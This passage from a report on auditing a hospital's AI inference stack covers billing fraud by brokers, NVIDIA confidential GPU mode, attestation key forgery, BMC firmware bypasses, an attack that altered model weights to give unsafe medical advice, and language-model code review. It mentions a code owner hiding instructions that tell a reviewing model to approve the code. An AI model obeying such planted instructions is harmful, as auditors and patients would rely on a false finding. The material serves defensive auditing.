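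A reseller, or broker, that passes requests to other providers can also overcharge using valid receipts. Suppose an AI agent makes two calls, one costing 2 cents and the other 5. The broker leaves out the first receipt and lists the second twice, so the bill comes to 10 cents instead of 7. Each listed receipt has a valid signature, and the total matches the sum of the listed receipts.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called TokenProv to catch this. The user signs an authorisation that limits spending and the models that can be used. Each time a call passes from the agent's software to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign a record of the handover. The auditor requires exactly one receipt for every call that a provider accepted, then recalculates the bill. Either party to a handover can submit its copy directly, so a broker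 can't hide a call just by leaving it out of the bill. The provider commits to its evidence before anyone selects the request for an audit, and can put off the compute-heavy proof until the request is selected.

In tests on five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request while the user waited, and throughput stayed between 94 and 107 percent of normal. Figures above 100 probably reflect variation between runs. For a request with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the protocol's processing time during the request from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

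TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, but so did a simpler comparison system that cross-checked signed records, so these results are little evidence of the proofs' value. The proofs that Du and colleagues timed cover the token charges and the link to the right request, but don't show that the stated model ran. When the agent's software, the broker and the provider all colluded on a consistent false story, the audit accepted it in all 500 trials. If the hospital keeps its own signed records, the hosting firm can't arrange that collusion alone, because the hospital runs the software that sends its requests.

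## Auditing components that the vendor controls or keeps closed

The hospital can keep its own signed records and have an auditor rerun its model, but neither the hospital nor the auditor can inspect the GPU firmware that the attestation report and the encryption depend on. NVIDIA writes that firmware, keeps its source code secret, and is the only company that can sign a new version. What an auditor can learn about such a component depends on whether the vendor keeps the source secret, controls the signing, or both.

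| Obstacle | Example in the hospital's stack | What the auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret source | GPU firmware, and much of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs | Test it from outside, or ask for a review under a confidentiality agreement |
| Missing specifications | GPU control registers that no public document describes | Record how the part behaves, without knowing how it should behave |
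| Updates the vendor can push | The cloud company's hypervisor | Ask for notice of changes and repeat the tests after each one |
| Signing keys only the vendor holds | Firmware that runs only with NVIDIA's signature | Ask who can use the key, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it |
| Verification services the vendor runs | NVIDIA's lists of expected measurements and revoked certificates | Keep dated copies and look for unexplained changes |
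| Contracts that forbid testing | Terms of a cloud or model service | Get written permission first |

Removing one obstacle can leave the others in place. If NVIDIA published its firmware source, the auditor might find a flaw, but the hosting firm couldn't install a corrected version unless NVIDIA signed it.

### Reconstructing NVIDIA's confidential mode from outside

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) from IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out how NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode operates and whether it protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU. They faced three obstacles. NVIDIA's white papers show the GPU's security processors in diagrams but hardly explain them, and its patents use language broad enough to cover many designs. Most of the software is closed, although NVIDIA has published the source of its kernel drivers and some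 attestation tools. The system is also complicated, because NVIDIA added the protection to older components that already moved data in several ways.

The researchers added recording code to the open drivers to see which part of the GPU received each command. They couldn't do this with CUDA, so they replaced OpenSSL, an encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy that recorded every call. They made the recordings readable using the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's developer kit, then compared the results with the patents. Their server had eight H100s, but they tested only one because the server's software could protect only one GPU at a time.

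They identified the main parts of the design. One processor in the GPU checks firmware signatures at start-up. Another manages the GPU and agrees on a secret with the driver, which both use to derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. A third decrypts and checks commands, and separate copy engines encrypt and decrypt large blocks of data. The managing processor's firmware usually comes with the driver, so the auditor should treat every driver update as a possible change to both, even though the hospital's inventory lists them separately.

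In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers (small storage locations that software uses to operate a device) from the host. Researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the register space with the mode off and then on. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94 percent to about 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, when the mode was on, and nearly all the others returned zero. A zero could mean the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists there. No public document explains what the 1,042 readable positions do, so outsiders can't tell whether exposing them is safe.

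The researchers then examined six paths that data takes between the protected virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What the host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the managing processor | Contents encrypted, but headers and queue positions readable and changeable |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted, but large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones |
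| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a new fault arrives |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Most data encrypted, but some queue positions and completion signals in the set-up channel unprotected |
| Erasing of GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, and completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown |

The flaw in the first path shows how unencrypted bookkeeping data can help an attacker. The driver lists the addresses of its commands in a table that the host can read, and the table's first entry is its own address. A malicious host can check the start of each 4,096-byte page until it finds that page's own address there, then use the table to locate every command in the queue. It can't read or alter the contents of the commands, but by changing the queue positions it may be able to make the GPU skip a command,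 repeat one or process them in a different order. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data too. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA, and they did not show an attacker reading a prompt in any of them.

The researchers learned least about how patient notes and model weights travel to the GPU, the path that matters most to the hospital. This data goes through CUDA, and the important parts of CUDA are closed. The researchers saw CUDA request two sets of keys but couldn't see everything it encrypted with them, so they acknowledge that their account of this path is speculative. They also couldn't establish which processor produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents identify different ones. They tested a single H100, so their results don't cover traffic between the two GPUs that hold each copy of the hospital's model.

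The hospital's auditor could also send an invented patient note through vLLM on a test machine, then search for its text in the memory that the host can read. Finding the text would prove a leak, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that there was none, because the text could appear briefly or in another form.

### Keys and checking services in the vendor's hands

NVIDIA also supplies most of the evidence about its own GPUs. The hospital's verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root. Some of these come from the driver, which an attacker could have tampered with, so the verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate. It then uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The GPU's report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with expected values from another NVIDIA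 service.

Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's certification key could forge this evidence without owning a GPU:

1. The forger creates an ordinary key pair on a laptop and certifies it as the key of a genuine GPU.
2. The hospital sends its random number.
3. The forger writes a report with that number, the expected measurements and confidential mode switched on, and signs it.

Every signature in the report would lead to NVIDIA's root, so the hospital couldn't detect the forgery by checking them. Gloria Z points out that the same is true of AMD and Intel, and considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of the design to accept.

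Forging identities is worse than physically extracting a key from one chip, because the hospital can reject a single stolen identity, while the forger can create as many new ones as needed. A list of chips recorded at installation would exclude the forged identities, but it wouldn't help if somebody had kept a copy of a listed chip's own key when the manufacturer loaded it. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences, so nobody has to load a key into the chip.

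NVIDIA has little reason to risk its business for one hospital's notes. The hospital should worry more about a thief, or a government that could order the company to sign something. Even they would probably choose a more valuable target.

### Management firmware, hypervisors and model APIs

#### The second computer inside the server

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators switch the server on, see its screen and update its firmware remotely. It works independently of the main operating system. The hospital's eleven-entry inventory doesn't include a BMC, so the auditor should add it.

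*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how hard it was to fix one flaw in controllers from the server maker Supermicro. Each firmware update contains a table listing the parts that the signature covers, and the controller trusted the table in the uploaded file. An attacker could move the genuine contents to an unused part of the file, put malicious software in their old place and change the table to point to the moved contents. The controller would verify the signature on the genuine contents and then install the malicious software.

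The flaw became public in January 2025. Ivanov's team at the security firm Binarly bypassed the first fix, found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and then bypassed the next round of fixes. The third round, in January 2026, withstood the team's tests. But Supermicro still hadn't changed its signing keys, and on one board an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass the new checks because of where they ran. An auditor who accepted at any time in 2025 that the flaw was patched would have been wrong.

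Other vendors besides Supermicro have had similar problems. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, researcher HD Moore reported 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management controllers from eight vendors. The new flaws could let an attacker into roughly one in three controllers on the internal networks he sampled without cracking a password. The affected software included OpenBMC, whose source is public, so publishing source code doesn't by itself prevent such flaws.

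In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on a model using such access. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents the demonstration as made with NVIDIA. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the attackers changed the model's weights in memory, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, but it required network access to the BMC or to a data processing unit, another chip that helps run the server, and some security settings had to be off. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them.

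A hash of the weights file wouldn't reveal this attack, but recomputing sampled answers could, if the sample included answers the attack had changed. The auditor should also check that nobody can reach the BMC from the hospital's network, the internet or other customers' machines.

#### Hypervisor flaws that customers never hear about

The hospital's auditor can't inspect the cloud company's hypervisor, and the company can replace it without telling anyone. In 2025, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam presented L1TF Reloaded, an attack that combines two older processor flaws to read data through the hypervisor. They used it from one virtual machine on Google Cloud to recover the private key of a web server in another.

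Customers learned of that flaw because outside researchers published it. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that cloud providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without any action by customers. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for such flaws when they are critical, but the providers judge which ones are. Without a CVE number, a flaw can't appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Bug bounty programmes don't guarantee disclosure either, because they are voluntary and nobody has to publish their results. There is also no systematic way to check whether a flaw in one provider's cloud exists in another's.

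The providers are right that a customer can't do anything about a flaw that is already fixed, but the hospital may need to know whether its notes were exposed before the fix, as customers did when Copilot's audit log had gaps. An auditor shouldn't treat a lack of published flaws as evidence that a hypervisor is safe. The contract should require notice of every flaw that affected the hospital's machines, with the dates.

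#### Models behind an API

If the hospital switched to a closed model, the vendor could change the model without the hospital noticing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in the March 2023 version to 51 percent in the June version. Some vendors let customers request a dated version, but the customer must still trust the vendor not to change it. The hospital could send a fixed set of invented notes every day and look for changes in the summaries.

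Even such tests may need permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research, because researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The hospital's contract should permit testing, including deliberately awkward requests, and allow the hospital to publish serious findings after a fixed delay.

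### What the remedies can fix

A second, independent root of trust, like the one Apple requires for its servers at Google, makes a false report harder to produce. Suppose each of two vendors has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its keys in a given year. If the risks are unrelated, an attacker who needs both sets has a 0.01 percent chance of getting them that year. The benefit is smaller if both vendors use the same supplier or answer to the same government.

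Some roots of trust have open designs, which anyone can check for mistakes. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into a larger processor. OpenTitan is a similar project that also covers separate security chips, and some Chromebooks use its design. However, a buyer can't easily check that a finished chip matches the published design. The chip's other firmware can also remain closed, and the manufacturer may still control the keys. If an H100 had a Caliptra-style root, its CUDA path would be no easier to inspect than it is now.

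Firmware review programmes get closer to the code that handles the notes. The Open Compute Project, through which large data-centre operators share hardware designs, runs one called S.A.F.E. A vendor hires an approved security firm to examine its firmware, and the firm publishes a short report with the hash of the version it examined, so customers can check whether they are running that version. However, the vendor pays the reviewer and helps set the scope, the public report leaves out most of the detail, and every new version needs another review.

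Of these remedies, a review of the exact firmware version would help the hospital most, because an ordinary bug is more likely than a forged NVIDIA signature. The hospital is too small a customer to demand such a review from NVIDIA. A group of hospitals, or a cloud company that buys thousands of GPUs, would have a better chance of getting one.

### Examining secrets without releasing them

Vendors have good reasons to keep some material secret. Firmware can reveal how a chip works and help a competitor copy years of design work. It may also contain code that the vendor has licensed from others and can't publish. Source code can help attackers find flaws before customers install the fixes. A developer that releases its model's weights can't take them back. These reasons are weaker for a description of what an exposed register does, which is what Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA for. They don't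 justify withholding code from a reviewer who can't leave with a copy.

#### On-site review

In an on-site review, auditors read the code on the vendor's premises, usually on a computer without an internet connection, and the vendor checks their notes before they leave. Microsoft has let governments inspect its source code this way for years. The contract should limit the vendor's check to trade secrets and unfixed flaws, so that the vendor can't remove findings merely because they are embarrassing.

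The auditors also need to check that the source code they review matches the firmware on the hospital's machine. They should watch the vendor build the firmware from that source and compare its hash with that of the installed version. If the hashes differ and the vendor can't explain why, the auditors can't treat the review as evidence about the installed firmware.

#### Secret tests on a secret model

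*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses audits in which the developer wants to keep its weights secret from the auditor, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them.

Before sending their encrypted material to a trusted execution environment, the developer and the auditor each check its hardware report. Software inside the environment runs the tests in a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can access. It then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to one overall result, and publishes the statement in a log. Later, a protected server can refuse to load any model whose hash doesn't match the one in the statement, and can give users a signed record with each answer.

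The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on processors in Amazon's cloud, without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. Generating 300 answers of 500 tokens each would take almost 23 hours on the prototype and about 12 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of the GPU, but this figure matches their unprotected CPU test. The protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They expect a version that uses protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

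Compression also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model to 51.4 percent for the protected one. An auditor can use the log to prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that the two behave alike, so an audit should test the version that users get.

Everyone still has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from a second vendor, so that a false result would pass only if both systems produced it. But as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, the secrets would then be on two systems, and a break-in at either could leak them. If each system has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak from at least one is about 2 percent.

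#### A language model that reads the code

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes having a language model read secret code inside the protected area. An outside auditor asks the model questions, and it can answer only true, false, unsure or error. The code's owner commits to a hash of every file before the session, and both sides sign a running record of what the model reads.

The short answers limit how much can leak. Four possible answers carry at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions gives away at most

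40 × log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 80 bits

This is far too little to copy a program, but the limit applies only to each session. A questioner would need at least four sessions to learn a 256-bit key, so the owner must also limit the total number of questions.

Rowstron tested the method on 21 published research programs, treating their code as secret. An audit of five broad questions took 20 to 85 minutes. When given the matching paper, the system reported that 18 programs implemented what the paper described, two did so partly and one didn't. When given the wrong paper, it correctly reported in all 21 cases that the program didn't implement it.

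It was less reliable on the questions that would matter for firmware. Three of the five questions were about the code alone, so changing the paper shouldn't have affected the answers. Rowstron counts 18 changed answers and puts this at less than 20 percent, but 18 of the 63 answers to those questions is about 29 percent. The answer to whether the program implemented its cryptography correctly changed for eight of the 21 programs, and five of those switched between yes and no.

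The experiment also didn't protect any secrets. Rowstron only simulated the trusted execution environment, and the code went to a commercial model at Google. A smaller model inside the protected area would keep the code private but would probably analyze it less accurately. The owner could also hide instructions in the code that tell the model to approve it. The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but the auditor might still receive a false answer. For now, the hospital could use this method to decide which parts of a program a human should read, but shouldn't accept its results for encryption code.

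### Who can demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. These powers apply to the company that provides the model. The Act requires that company to protect the physical infrastructure of any model with "systemic risk", so the powers could extend to its serving stack where the Commission needs to examine that model's security. They probably don't cover NVIDIA's firmware, or a hosting firm that only runs a model it has downloaded.

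Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, concern AI developers and their safety commitments. They would cover the serving stack only where those commitments do, for example in a promise to protect weights from theft. California's auditor registry may help the hospital find an auditor, but registration doesn't give an auditor the right to enter a data centre or read a vendor's code.

NVIDIA, which makes part of the hospital's stack, signed the White House accord of September 2026 along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could examine GPU firmware under the accord only if NVIDIA agreed.

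None of these measures gives the hospital's own auditor a right of access. The hospital has to get that right through its contract with the hosting firm. The firm can open its own systems to the auditor and pass on some demands to the cloud company, but it can't grant access to NVIDIA's source code.

### Wording a finding about an uninspected part

When financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they call this a scope limitation. Depending on how much the missing evidence matters, they either qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The hospital's auditor can do the same. "The GPUs protect patient notes" would claim too much, and "the GPU firmware could not be verified" would leave out everything the tests did establish. A better finding would be:

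On 6 October 2026, all eight GPUs reported that confidential mode was on. Their signatures traced back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and their measurements matched the values that NVIDIA publishes for this firmware version. The auditor did not inspect the firmware or the closed parts of CUDA, and found no independent review of either. The conclusion that the cloud company cannot read patient notes on the GPUs therefore assumes that this software works as NVIDIA describes and that nobody has misused NVIDIA's keys. The finding applies until the driver or the firmware changes.

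The auditor should decline to give a conclusion if there is almost no evidence either way. For example, the cloud company may have fixed hypervisor flaws last year without telling its customers. The auditor should then write, "The auditor could not determine whether earlier hypervisor flaws exposed patient notes, because the cloud company does not disclose all the flaws it fixes." Writing "The auditor found no sign that these flaws exposed patient notes" would sound reassuring even though the auditor had no way to check.

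The hospital should keep a list of these assumptions, with the component, version and vendor for each. If NVIDIA later announces a flaw in that firmware version or the theft of a signing key, the hospital can see at once which findings the auditor has to recheck, and stop sending notes to the affected machines until the auditor has rechecked them.
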